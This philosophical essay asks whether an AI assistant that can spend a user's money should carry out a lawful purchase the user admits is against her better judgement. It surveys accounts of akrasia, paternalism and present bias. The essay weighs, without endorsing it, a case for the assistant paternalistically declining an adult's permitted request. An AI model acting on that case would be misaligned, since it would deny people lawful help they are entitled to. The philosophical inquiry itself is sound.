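# Akrasia and voluntary choice: should an AI respect what a person chooses against their own better judgement?

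## What is a choice against one's own better judgement, and why is it a problem for an assistant?

Akrasia is the philosophical term for freely and intentionally doing one thing while thinking that something else one could do would be better. Plato wrote about it, and most work since then concerns whether people can act this way at all and whether doing so is always irrational. A separate question is what others should do when such a person turns to them for help. Someone may ask a bartender or a friend with a car for something while admitting that they shouldn't have it. AI assistants that can spend a user's money can now receive such requests too, and their makers have to decide how the assistants should respond.

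Maya, an invented user, is an adult whose assistant can pay with her card. On Sunday she tells it that she is saving for a flat and doesn't want to buy clothes late at night. At 11.40 pm on Wednesday she asks it to order a 300-dollar coat and says she knows she will regret buying it. The coat is in stock and she has the money.

Software already exists that could carry out Maya's request. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for software agents to pay for things on a user's behalf, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each payment, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Maya would pass that check, which would confirm her identity and her approval, but not whether she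 thinks the purchase is a good idea.

### One message, four states of mind

At least four different stories fit what Maya writes on Wednesday.

1. She is making a mistake. She believes that the shop takes returns, expects to wake up sorry, and plans to send the coat back. In fact the shop sells it as a final sale.
2. She has changed her mind. Since Sunday she has decided that she does not want the flat after all. She expects a twinge when the card bill comes and thinks the coat worth it.
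3. She cannot stop herself. She has closed the shop's page six times tonight and opened it seven, and by now she lacks the capacity to resist. This is compulsion.
4. She sees everything clearly and orders the coat anyway. She knows that it cannot go back, she still wants the flat, she could shut the laptop and go to bed, and she thinks that she should.

Only the fourth is akrasia, but all four look the same to the assistant. In each, she uses the same words at the same hour, and the assistant has the same record of what she told it on Sunday.

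Saying "I know I will regret it" does not by itself show that Maya is choosing against her better judgement, because a person can expect to regret something and still think it the right thing to do. Someone who leaves a party early to catch the last train may know that she will be sorry she left. In the second story, Maya is predicting how she will feel, and she stands by the purchase. In the fourth, she uses the same sentence to say that she should not buy it.

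The differences matter because they change how an order or a refusal would affect her. If she is mistaken, one fact about the returns policy may settle the matter. If she has changed her mind, an assistant that insists on Sunday's plan is holding her to something she has dropped. In the fourth story, she isn't missing a fact and her plan isn't out of date.

### The terms, with the coat as the example

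The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that a person's "better judgement" is their judgement about which option is better overall, and the phrase doesn't imply that the judgement itself is superior. In the entry's examples, Julie picks the more expensive of two options, perhaps a week in Paris over a week in Peoria, and Jimmy picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal that he knows to be healthier. Neither choice is puzzling, because an option can be worse in cost or health and still be better overall, as Julie and Jimmy presumably thought theirs were. Joseph's choice is puzzling because he does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered.

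So ordering the coat is akrasia only if Maya thinks that, with the warmth, the pleasure and the money all counted, not ordering it is better. She can know that the coat is expensive and will delay the flat without thinking this. The judgement also has to be her own. If her mother or the company behind the assistant thinks 300 dollars is too much for a coat, acting against that opinion is not akrasia.

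More exact accounts usually start from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. A person acts akratically, or in his word "incontinently", when she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Christine Tappolet notes in her encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* that philosophers often also require the action to be free, which excludes compulsion, and the person to hold the judgement when she acts, which excludes a change of mind. Alfred Mele calls what remains "strict akratic action". The mistaken Maya is excluded for a different reason. She means to order a coat she can send back, and she sees nothing much wrong with that.

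"Free" here can mean only that nothing forces the person to act, which requires no elaborate metaphysics. Tappolet's *Self-control and Akrasia* gives the example of a Ulysses who fails to get himself tied to the mast and jumps overboard to follow the Sirens, against his better judgement. Nothing forces him to jump, just as nothing forces Maya in the fourth story. Socrates denied that anyone freely acts against their own better judgement, and philosophers still argue over how it is possible, though most now accept that it happens.

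"Akratic" comes from the Greek for a lack of self-control, and philosophers have often used it interchangeably with "incontinent" and "weak-willed", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. Richard Holton, however, reserves "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to hold out against desires she expects to have later, and Maya's Sunday statement looks very much like one. Holton's usage is worth keeping because a person can give up a resolution too readily without acting against her judgement. Maya would have done this if, by 11.40 pm, she had persuaded herself on flimsy grounds that the coat was the best use of the money.

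A voluntary choice is one that a person makes knowingly and without coercion or compulsion. The Maya who has changed her mind chooses voluntarily. The mistaken Maya does not know something that matters to her, and the compelled Maya cannot hold back, so neither chooses fully voluntarily. On many accounts voluntariness comes in degrees, and tiredness at the end of a long day might reduce it without removing it. The akratic Maya also chooses voluntarily, which is a large part of what makes her case hard. As Tappolet reports in *Weakness of Will*, Aristotle took akratic action to be voluntary action that a person performs despite knowing that it is bad, or at least less than the best.

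Consent can be actual or hypothetical. Actual consent is agreement a person gives. On Wednesday Maya actually consents to the purchase. If she had told the assistant on Sunday, "If I ask you for clothes late at night, refuse," she would have actually consented to a refusal in advance. But she only told it what she wanted to avoid, not what it should do if she asked. Hypothetical consent is agreement a person never gave but would have given under some condition. For Maya, the condition might be that someone had asked her on Sunday, or that she was rested and thinking about the flat. Whether she would have agreed can depend on which condition we choose.

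Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with someone for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets three conditions. First, one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, by action or omission. Second, it does so without the other's consent. Third, it does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote their interests, values or good. If the assistant declines to order the coat because the shop's website does not accept payments from software agents, the third condition is not met, so the refusal is not paternalistic. If it declines for the sake of the flat, the third condition is met. Dworkin finds the first condition the trickiest to pin down, and it is hard to apply here because Maya can still buy the coat herself on the shop's website.

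*Internal and External Paternalism* gives another definition, whose second condition is met by acting against a person's will, without his consent, or in a way that is contrary or indifferent to his values, preferences or desires. These usually go together, but a refusal on Wednesday would go against the will Maya has just expressed while serving what she values. It would therefore meet the condition in the first way but arguably not in the last.

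Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough, as when a passer-by stops a man from stepping onto a bridge he does not know is broken. Hard paternalism also interferes with voluntary choices. Telling the mistaken Maya about the returns policy, and holding her order until she had read it, would be only soft paternalism. Blocking the akratic Maya's order for her own good would apparently be hard paternalism, even though she agrees that the coat is a bad idea.

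### Two ways of respecting her

Suppose the fourth story is true. The assistant can order the coat, which is what Maya asks for, or decline, which fits what she thinks best. Someone could defend either course as respecting her.

The argument for placing the order is that the money and the decision are hers. She raised the main objection herself, so she did not overlook it, and she still gave the instruction. An assistant that declined would be treating an adult's clear request as a symptom.

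The defence of declining starts from the fact that the assistant would not be substituting its own taste in coats, or its own view of thrift, for Maya's. Nobody here claims to know better than Maya what is good for her, as paternalists are usually accused of doing. Maya and anyone who would stop her agree about the coat. They disagree about whether that agreement gives anyone but Maya the standing to act on it.

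For the same reason, the conflict is not simply between respecting a person and looking after her. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, distinguishes care for a person's wellbeing from respect for her will. An assistant that refused because new coats are bad value would be acting out of care, or something like it. If it refused because Maya herself judges against the purchase, it could claim to be acting on her will, but it could claim the same if it placed the order.

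Recent work on AI usually describes a conflict between a system's assessment of what is good for a user and the user's own preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to support human flourishing, asks when a system may constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and what should happen when the system's assessment of that flourishing contradicts the user's actual preferences. It leaves both questions to future research. Much of the worry in such work is about who gave the system the authority to say what a good life is. Even without the system's assessment, there is a conflict in Maya's case, between her own judgement and her own choice. The assistant's opinion still matters, though, because it would have to judge which of the four stories it is dealing with.

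### Why "do what the user wants" does not settle it

For most requests, it is good enough for an assistant to do what its user wants and leave the rest to her. Grill explains why this usually seems sufficient. Liberal writing about liberty and autonomy has typically assumed that people know the relevant facts, have stable and coherent preferences, and act on them. When these assumptions hold, a person's choice, preference and will are the same. The mistaken Maya lacks a relevant fact, while the akratic Maya has the facts but fails to act on her preference, by which Grill means her overall evaluation rather than her choice.

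Once the assumptions fail, "what Maya wants" could mean the thing she is asking for, the thing she feels most like having at 11.40 pm, the option she judges best, or the thing she would ask for if she knew about the returns policy. The akratic Maya wants to buy the coat in the first two senses and to leave it in the shop in the third. Two engineers could truthfully say that their assistants do what she wants, even if one assistant is built to order the coat and the other to decline.

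A designer can write a more precise rule. The assistant could always follow the latest instruction, which works if Maya has changed her mind, but if she is making a mistake, it buys her a coat she cannot return. It could instead follow a standing rule until the user repeals it at a calmer time. That would protect Maya from the mistake, but if she no longer wants the flat, she would be stuck trying to override her own software over a plan she has given up. Either rule would settle the case, but the designer would still have to justify choosing it, and saying that the assistant should do what Maya "wants" does not justify either one.

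Products may soon have to combine rules set in advance with approval at the time of purchase. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases under rules about spending limits, product categories and time periods, though the first version has no such controls. If a user could set the rule "no clothes late at night" on Sunday and then approve a late-night clothes purchase by fingerprint on Wednesday, the system would have two conflicting instructions from the same person, and someone would need to have decided beforehand which one prevails.

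### The limits of the question

Maya is an adult, the purchase is lawful, and it mainly affects her. If any of these were not true, that alone would decide the matter. For instance, an assistant has reason to decline to help with a crime whatever the user thinks of the idea.

Harm to others changes the question because it affects people who did not make the choice. Grill's encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* says that John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* that people should be free to do as they like as long as they do not harm others, and that society has no right to intervene in matters that concern only a person herself and consenting others. If Maya were paying for the coat with rent money that belonged to her flatmate, the reason against buying it would be the flatmate's claim to the money, which would be just as strong if Maya thought the coat an excellent idea. The line is not perfectly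 sharp, because a partner who is saving for the same flat has some stake in what Maya spends. This is why the effects need only fall mainly on her.

Incapacity also changes the question. Mill, as Dworkin reads him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the burden of proof on whoever would interfere with an adult of sound mind, and reverses it for a child. A young child or a delirious adult may have no settled judgement to choose against, and other people have to ask who should decide for them and by what standard. The compelled Maya is a borderline case because she is generally of sound mind, but one act of hers on one night is not fully voluntary. The question still includes her because an assistant that has only her message to go on cannot tell her apart from the Maya who could have gone to bed.

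## Can a person freely do what they judge to be worse?

In the fourth story, Maya ordered the coat even though she thought she should go to bed and could have done so. Philosophers since Plato have argued that nobody freely acts against their own judgement like this. If they are right, everyone who sends such a message is mistaken, has changed her mind or cannot help herself, and a designer needs to plan for only those three cases.

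### Socrates: she has measured badly

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues against the popular opinion that someone can know what is best, be able to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes him. He assumes that the pleasant is good and the painful bad. Choosing well then means weighing pleasures and pains correctly, the greater against the smaller and the nearer against the more remote, a skill Socrates calls an art of measurement. Someone who ends up with less good than he could have had has measured wrongly because he lacks knowledge. Socrates concludes that what most people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

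At 11.40 pm Maya can buy the coat with one tap, while the flat may be years away. Socrates would say that the pleasure of the coat looks larger than it is because it is near, and that if Maya measured it properly she wouldn't buy the coat. He also gets his listeners to agree that no one willingly goes after what he merely thinks is bad, so his argument applies even if Maya has only an opinion about the coat and not knowledge.

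This describes a lot of late-night shopping well, but those shoppers have made a wrong estimate, and the akratic Maya already gives the estimate Socrates would want from her. To rule out her case, he also has to claim that people always take the available option they think best. He says that doing otherwise is apparently not in human nature, but most people were disputing that very claim. He also argues that if pleasure is the good, then "he did the bad thing because pleasure overcame him" means "he did the bad thing because good overcame him", which sounds absurd. It sounds less absurd if a nearby good can move someone more than he thinks it is worth.

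### Aristotle: she knows, but is not using what she knows

Aristotle tries to explain how a person can act against knowledge she has. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he points out that "know" has two senses. A person can be using her knowledge, or she can have it without using it, as when she is asleep. Aristotle thinks it would be extraordinary for her to act against knowledge she is using, but he sees nothing strange in her acting against knowledge she isn't using.

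In his example, someone believes that she shouldn't taste sweet things. She also believes that sweet things are pleasant, and she can see that the thing in front of her is sweet. If she has an appetite for sweets, she connects what she sees with the belief about pleasure and not with the rule, and she eats. Maya may likewise have a rule against buying clothes late at night and a belief that new clothes are lovely. When the coat is on her screen, only that belief affects what she does.

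Aristotle compares akratic people to those who are asleep, mad or drunk. Maya says clearly and correctly that she will regret the purchase, but on Aristotle's view her saying so doesn't prove that she fully knows it. Drunk people can recite the verses of Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they don't yet know. He says akratic people speak like actors on a stage. He grants that Socrates was partly right, because passion never overpowers knowledge in the full sense.

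With this answer, Aristotle could dismiss anything Maya said. She could explain how much buying the coat would delay the flat and what she would advise a friend to do, and he could still call it recitation. Sometimes he would be right. But the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which it's hard to believe that the person is only reciting. A college serves an ice-cream dessert cut into exactly one segment per diner, and Austin helps himself to two. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down. People often give in to temptation, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". Someone who counts the segments and the diners and then takes two isn't much like a drunk. Aristotle may have explained akrasia in the heat of the moment but not clear-eyed akrasia.

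Some of Aristotle's other remarks fit the clear-eyed person better. Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that the akratic acts willingly and is only half-wicked, like a city that passes all the right decrees but doesn't use them. The members of a city council can be fully aware of their laws while ignoring them. But Aristotle makes this comparison just after repeating the one with sleep and drink, so he doesn't seem to have thought he was describing a different kind of case.

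### Hare's denial and Davidson's puzzle

R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, reached Socrates's conclusion from the purpose of words like "ought". He held that value judgements guide conduct, so when Maya sincerely thinks "I ought to close the laptop", she is also telling herself "let me close the laptop". He argued that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to herself, and is physically and psychologically able to carry it out at once, will do so. If Maya orders the coat, then either she is unable to stop or she doesn't really think that she ought to. She might be using "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people would say. Both happen, but neither seems true of Austin and his ice cream. Hare thought it was worse to deny that judging something best has a special tie to doing it, because acting against one's judgement would then be no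 odder than noticing the roundest stone nearby and picking up another, and people do find it odder than that.

Donald Davidson wanted to keep the tie between judging and acting and also to admit that akrasia happens. His 1970 paper sets out a puzzle that has shaped most of the discussion since. Each of these claims is hard to give up:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do the thing she wants more if she does either of them intentionally.
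2. If a person judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, then she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes act akratically.

Suppose Maya judges that it would be better to leave the coat than to order it, and believes she is free to do either. Given the link from judging to wanting, she wants to leave it more than she wants to order it. Given the link from wanting to doing, she will leave it if she intentionally does one or the other. But in the fourth story she intentionally orders it. It seems that either akrasia is impossible or one of the links is false. Davidson thought no one could prove that akratic acts occur, but he was "absolutely certain" that they do.

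Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in his definition of akrasia but not in his principle linking judgement to wanting. He argued that judging an option better all things considered is a different kind of judgement from simply judging it better.

When Maya thinks about the coat, she starts with judgements such as "in light of the price, leaving it is better" and "in light of the cold weather, ordering it is better". These don't contradict each other, because each is about only one consideration. She can then combine everything she thinks relevant and judge that, in light of all of it, leaving the coat is better. This is still a judgement about what the considerations support, and she has not yet concluded that leaving the coat is better, full stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her position to that of a detective, Hercule Poirot,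 who thinks that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it, and may want more evidence first.

For Davidson, the unconditional judgement is the one that amounts to an intention. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that people can reach it from only some of the considerations they have in mind. The akratic Maya does this:

| Maya's judgement | What she favours |
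|---|---|
| In light of the warmth and how good it looks... | ordering the coat |
| In light of everything I have considered... | leaving the coat |
| Without qualification... | ordering the coat |

Both links hold for the last row, because she judges without qualification that ordering is better, wants that option more, and orders. She is also akratic because of the judgement in the row above. So Davidson can keep all three of his claims.

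Davidson still thought Maya irrational. He held that a rational person follows a "principle of continence", which requires her to do what she judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. Maya has a reason to order the coat, since it is warm, but by her own judgement she has no good enough reason to order it rather than leave it. Davidson said that such a person can't make sense of her own behaviour and finds something "essentially surd" in it.

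The main objection is that people also seem to act against their unconditional judgements. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam says that he doesn't. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has never quite concluded that abstaining is better. But Sam isn't waiting for more evidence, as Poirot is, and he seems to have made up his mind about what would be best. Tenenbaum notes that David Pears also thought that some akratic people act against their unconditional judgement.

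Alfred Mele (2005), in *Weakness of the Will*, avoids the difficulty by denying that people must want most what they judge best. He argues that people usually judge what is best by evaluating the things they desire, but that the strength of a desire doesn't always match the evaluation. Someone can want a thing more because it is close, because it is in plain view or because of how they attend to it, without thinking any better of it. Maya can zoom in on the coat until she wants it badly and still think, without qualification, that she should leave it. This seems the most natural account of her, but if a desire moves her against everything she thinks, it is no longer obvious that she orders the coat freely.

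### Could she have resisted?

Gary Watson illustrated this worry with a case quoted in Hieronymi's *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (2007). A woman takes a drink that will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. If she is reckless, she thinks the drink is worth it. If she is weak, she takes it against her better judgement. If she is compelled, she also takes it against her better judgement, but because her desire to drink is irresistible. Most people would say that the weak woman could have resisted and the compelled woman could not. Watson asked why, in that case, the weak woman didn't resist.

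Mele sets out the possible explanations of why the weak-willed woman didn't resist drinking, and Watson's reasons for rejecting them. If she chose not to resist, Watson argued, she must have changed her mind about what was best, so she was no longer acting against her judgement. Nor could she have made too little effort because she thought more wasn't worth the trouble, since judging it best not to drink includes thinking the effort worthwhile. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, that is a different fault from weakness. Watson concluded that she was unable to resist, just as the compelled woman was.

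He still distinguished weakness from compulsion, but on different grounds. People expect one another to acquire ordinary skills of self-control. The weak woman falls short of that standard, whereas the compelled woman has a desire that would defeat even someone who met it. On this view, a person can be to blame for giving in even if she couldn't have resisted at the time, because she could and should have developed more self-control.

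That may settle whom to blame, but Maya's assistant needs to know how much weight to give her order. If she couldn't have stopped herself at 11.40 pm, her order is poor evidence of what she has decided to do with her money, even if she ought to have learned better habits years ago.

Mele replies with stories in which someone chooses not to resist without changing her mind about what is best. In one, Alex and his friend Bob want to become blood brothers by cutting their palms and shaking hands. Alex weighs his dislike of being cut, judges it best to go ahead at once, and chooses to do so. As the knife comes close to his skin, he stops. He has abandoned his choice and chosen not to fight his aversion any further for now. He still thinks he should do it, and he is annoyed with himself for backing out. If this story makes sense, choosing not to resist doesn't require a new judgement, and Watson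 has ruled out that explanation too quickly. In a related reply, Wall (2009) argues in *Akrasia and self-control* that Watson relies on an unstated principle about evaluation that can fail.

Mele also lists ways people can weaken a desire. They can turn their attention away from what makes its object attractive, promise themselves a reward for holding out, or picture a wedge of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco. Maya could have closed the photographs and looked at flats. Mele thinks that in many cases of akrasia, people have such resources and don't use them. Watson could ask again why Maya didn't use hers, and whether she could have. So a defender of akrasia needs to explain what it is to have an ability that one doesn't use.

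Smith, in *Rational Capacities*, tries to do this. His main example, as Hieronymi retells it, is John, who fails to answer a question in a philosophical argument. In one version, John blanks, then thinks of the answer on the drive home: "Oh dear! Of course!" In another, he doesn't know the answer and has to learn it by reading. Smith says the John who blanked could have answered at the time and the ignorant John couldn't, because of how each would have done on many slightly different questions, asked in other words or at other moments. The John who blanked would have got most of them right, and something in how his mind works explains all those right answers together. A John who got the answer by luck would have failed the rest.

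We can apply the same test to Maya by imagining the same evening with small changes, such as a jacket instead of a coat, or the shop's page open at 11.20 instead of 11.40. If she closes the page in most of these variations because she thinks she should, then she had the capacity to resist on Wednesday and failed to use it. If she buys in nearly all of them, she probably lacked it. The test gives a clear meaning to "she could have resisted", but nobody can run the variations, and some cases remain borderline.

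Hieronymi doubts that blame depends on a capacity of this kind. She argues that people often make fair demands on others who can't yet meet them, and that facing such demands is partly how those others learn to meet them. Even if she is right about blame, Smith's capacity may still matter for consent, where the question is whether Maya was in control of what she did. *Weakness and compulsion* defends a simpler version of the common-sense view, that compulsive people are excused to the extent that they can't control their actions by their choices.

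Watson's argument depends on ruling out every other explanation, and the story of Alex provides at least one that he has not ruled out. Without his argument, there is little reason to think that everyone who gives in was unable to do otherwise. This does not prove that Maya could have resisted.

### Holton: breaking a resolution is something else

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton distinguishes akrasia, which is acting against one's judgement, from weakness of will, which is giving up on a plan. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should stop eating meat but keeps eating it. The man is akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to steak, he is also weak-willed. If he cheerfully says he has never intended to stop and never will, Holton finds his behaviour odd, and even culpable, but not weak-willed.

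Holton thinks breaking a resolution is weak-willed only if breaking it is unreasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, isn't weak-willed if he drinks after one day, and he would be stubborn to carry on.

Suppose instead that Maya had said nothing on Sunday and made no plan. She thinks saving would be better, shrugs, and orders the coat. She acts akratically, but she has no resolution to break, so an assistant that declined to help could not say it was holding her to one. In the reverse case, Maya resolves to save but then convinces herself that buying the coat is better, so she breaks her resolution without acting akratically.

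Alison McIntyre thinks that someone who breaks a resolution while admitting that she shouldn't is usually more rational than someone who invents an excuse, because she has at least stayed clear-headed about her reasons. An assistant that refused whenever a user admitted that a purchase was a bad idea would refuse Maya when she was honest and serve her when she had fooled herself, and users would soon learn not to admit their doubts.

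Holton first claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", but he withdrew the claim after running experiments with Joshua May. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, found that breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgement each make people more inclined to use the phrase, that neither is enough on its own, and that the morality of the act also makes a difference. Although either failure can occur without the other, *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) argues, drawing on Aristotle, that akrasia is more basic and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it.

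Holton argues that people keep resolutions by using willpower, which he takes to be a faculty separate from desire. Sticking to a resolution feels like a struggle, and people who regulate their emotions or thoughts against their inclinations show signs of effort such as a raised pulse and blood pressure. If he is right, a person can resist even her strongest desire, contrary to Davidson's link from wanting to doing, so Maya might have been able to hold out. But the physical signs show only that resisting takes effort, not that someone who gave in could have tried harder.

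### What each view makes of the order

If Socrates is right, Maya's order is a mistake, and the assistant might correct it by telling her how many more weeks she would have to save if she bought the coat. If she read this, agreed and still asked for the coat, Socrates would have to say that she hadn't properly taken it in, and it is hard to see when the assistant could stop explaining. Aristotle's view suggests waiting instead. He thought that akratic people regain their knowledge as drunk people do when they sober up, so if the assistant held the order until breakfast, Maya might by then be able to use what she knows.

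For Hare, if Maya is able to stop, her order shows what she now thinks she should do. The assistant would then have a new judgement to follow, and her remark about regret would only acknowledge what other people think. This would make the assistant's job easy, but it would require the assistant to disbelieve what Maya says.

Watson's argument gives us reason to think that compulsion weakens Maya's consent in the case of the coat. A designer should be slow to rely on it, because it would also mean that anyone who takes a second slice of cake against her better judgement was unable to refuse it. An assistant would then have grounds to doubt many ordinary requests from healthy adults.

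Davidson, Mele and Smith disagree about what goes on in Maya's mind, but they agree that she can freely order the coat, intentionally and without compulsion, while thinking that the balance of reasons is against it. Here the assistant has no fact to supply and no new judgement to follow, and it can't say that she was unable to stop. This is the only case in which it is hard to say whether the assistant would respect her by ordering the coat or by declining.

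## Is the better judgement always the one to side with?

Someone who refuses to order Maya's coat because Maya thinks she shouldn't have it is taking her side against a temptation only if her considered judgement represents her and her wish for the coat does not. But the wish is hers too, and she may have loved clothes since she was fifteen and wanted a flat only since March.

### Why the judgement might speak for her

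Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of this idea in 1971. People have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. If both take the drug, only the unwilling addict has acted on a desire he didn't want to act on. Although the craving was in his own mind, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own.

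Maya isn't an addict, and in the fourth story she could have gone to bed, but she may take sides in the same way. If she wants her wish to save to decide what she does, then on Frankfurt's account she has made that wish her own. But he doesn't require people to take sides according to what they think best. Maya could think the coat unwise and still want to be the sort of woman who buys splendid coats, and then his account wouldn't support an assistant that refused.

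Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, relies on what people value. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in doing this, rather than some value that good manners outweigh. Watson thinks people more often see some value in what they desire but want it more than they value it, as in Mele's account.

A friend who takes the racquet away deprives the player of nothing he values. Refusing Maya the coat is different, as another of Watson's comparisons helps to show. A man who abstains from sex because he thinks his desires are the work of the devil gives up nothing, in his own view, but a man who chooses celibacy after considering what he will miss does give something up. Maya is like the second man, because she weighed the warmth and pleasure of the coat before she judged against it. Even if an assistant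 is right to refuse, it deprives her of something she values.

### The regress

Watson objected that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are only more desires. If Maya's desire for the coat doesn't count as what she really wants merely because she has it, why should her desire about that desire? She might also have a third-order desire to stop being so hard on herself about clothes, and a fourth-order desire about that. Either the series never ends or it seems to end at an arbitrary point.

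Frankfurt replied that a person can end the regress of higher desires by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. He developed the reply in "Identification and Wholeheartedness", which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) lists as the sequel to his original paper. There he compares her to a person checking a sum, who could go on checking for ever but has a good reason to stop once he is sure of the answer and sure that further checks would confirm it. Similarly, someone who backs a desire without reservation has no conflict left for a higher desire to settle.

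Adrian Piper doubts that commitment can do this. She argues that people can't simply decide that no questions remain, and that running out of stamina for self-examination gives no authority to the last desire examined. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she also thinks that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values, because he doesn't explain why people should trust the values they have.

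Frankfurt's reply seems merely to postpone the difficulty in Maya's case, since a person who says "I shouldn't" and then does it may well have reservations about both options. Watson conceded a problem for his own view too in 1987, when he wrote that people sometimes throw themselves into something they don't think best because it is fun or thrilling, and feel no need to disown it. Maya might order the coat in that spirit.

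We still have a more modest reason to favour her judgement, because it probably represents more of what she cares about. She reached it by weighing the coat against the flat, whereas her love of clothes favours the coat regardless of the flat. How much more it represents depends on how well she weighed the two.

### Present bias: Monday against Wednesday

Economists often describe temptation as a person ranking the same options differently on different days. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 60 on Wednesday or one worth 100 on Thursday, and she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate.

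| When she compares them | Wednesday's reward | Thursday's reward | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30 | 50 | Thursday's |
| Tuesday | 30 | 50 | Thursday's |
| Wednesday | 60 | 50 | Wednesday's |

The rewards themselves stay the same all week. On Wednesday the smaller one becomes immediate, so she stops halving it, and her ranking reverses. This is present bias. The general version is the beta-delta formula:

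$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \delta^k u_{t+k}$$

Here $u_t$ is the value of what she gets on day $t$, $T$ is the last day under consideration, and $U_t$ is how good the whole sequence looks to her on day $t$. $\delta$ discounts each extra day of waiting by the same proportion, and $\beta$ applies a single discount to everything after today, however far off it is. In the example $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1. If $\beta$ were 1, her ranking could never reverse, because each passing day would raise the value of both rewards in the same proportion.

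The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in 1975 that a curve of a similar shape explains impulsive choice. On his account, value falls hyperbolically with delay: a reward's value is its size divided by $1 + kD$, where $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. With $k$ at 1 per day, the two rewards are worth 20 and 25 on Monday, and 60 and 50 on Wednesday, so the ranking reverses again. In 1997 the economist David Laibson used the simpler beta-delta form to study saving. He adapted it from work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak on how generations share resources.

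Maya's week looks like the table, with the flat ahead on Sunday and the coat ahead on Wednesday night. But someone who had changed her mind would show the same pattern. In the model, the person prefers the smaller reward on Wednesday, whereas the akratic Maya still thinks on Wednesday that she should leave the coat. To describe her, an economist has to add an assumption that isn't in the formula, which is that $\beta$ affects what she does but not what she thinks best.

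The formula also doesn't show whether Monday's ranking or Wednesday's is authoritative. If $\beta$ is 1/2, it halves the weight of whatever isn't immediate. Dividing the whole formula by $\beta$ leaves every ranking unchanged, but the formula then describes someone who doubles the weight of whatever is immediate.

Many economists nonetheless side with the judgement she makes on Monday. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin judge how well a person does by her long-run preferences, which means setting $\beta$ to 1, so that 100 is better than 60. If she were asked when neither reward was immediate, as on any day before Wednesday, she would choose the 100, and it would be odd if what was good for her depended on the day someone asked. People also pay for commitment devices, such as savings accounts they can't withdraw from early, which suggests that they endorse the long-run ranking themselves. But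 they sign up for these when neither reward is immediate, as on Monday, so this may not show that they still endorse that ranking on Wednesday.

Counting the days on which a person favours patience is weaker evidence than it seems, because on Monday and Tuesday she gives up nothing by favouring it. It is a little like asking people who have just had lunch how long the hungry should wait. The economist Douglas Bernheim has suggested that people deciding in advance may overthink and fail to appreciate the pleasures they plan to forgo. Robert Sugden goes further and defends the self who acts.

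Maya may also favour the coat when she looks back years later. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in 2006 that, as time passes, people regret past indulgence less and past self-denial more. If Maya's view from Sunday deserves extra weight because it is detached, her view of her twenties when she is seventy should get some too.

Siding with Monday's judgement looks easier in the example than it is, because Thursday's reward is worth more by definition, whereas nobody has given such values for a coat and a flat.

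### When the judgement is the mistake

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong, so he sets out to turn Jim in. When men hunting for runaways stop him, he instead leads them to think that the man on his raft is his father, sick with smallpox, and they keep away. Afterwards Huck feels that he has done wrong and been weak. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own judgement. Few readers wish that a friend had helped Huck follow his judgement and turn Jim in.

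Hare could say that Huck uses "wrong" only in the inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. That is hard to reconcile with his guilt, or with his setting out to give Jim up. A better reason for caution about the example is that Huck's choice affected Jim's freedom, so it doesn't show that people can also do well to defy their judgement in their own affairs.

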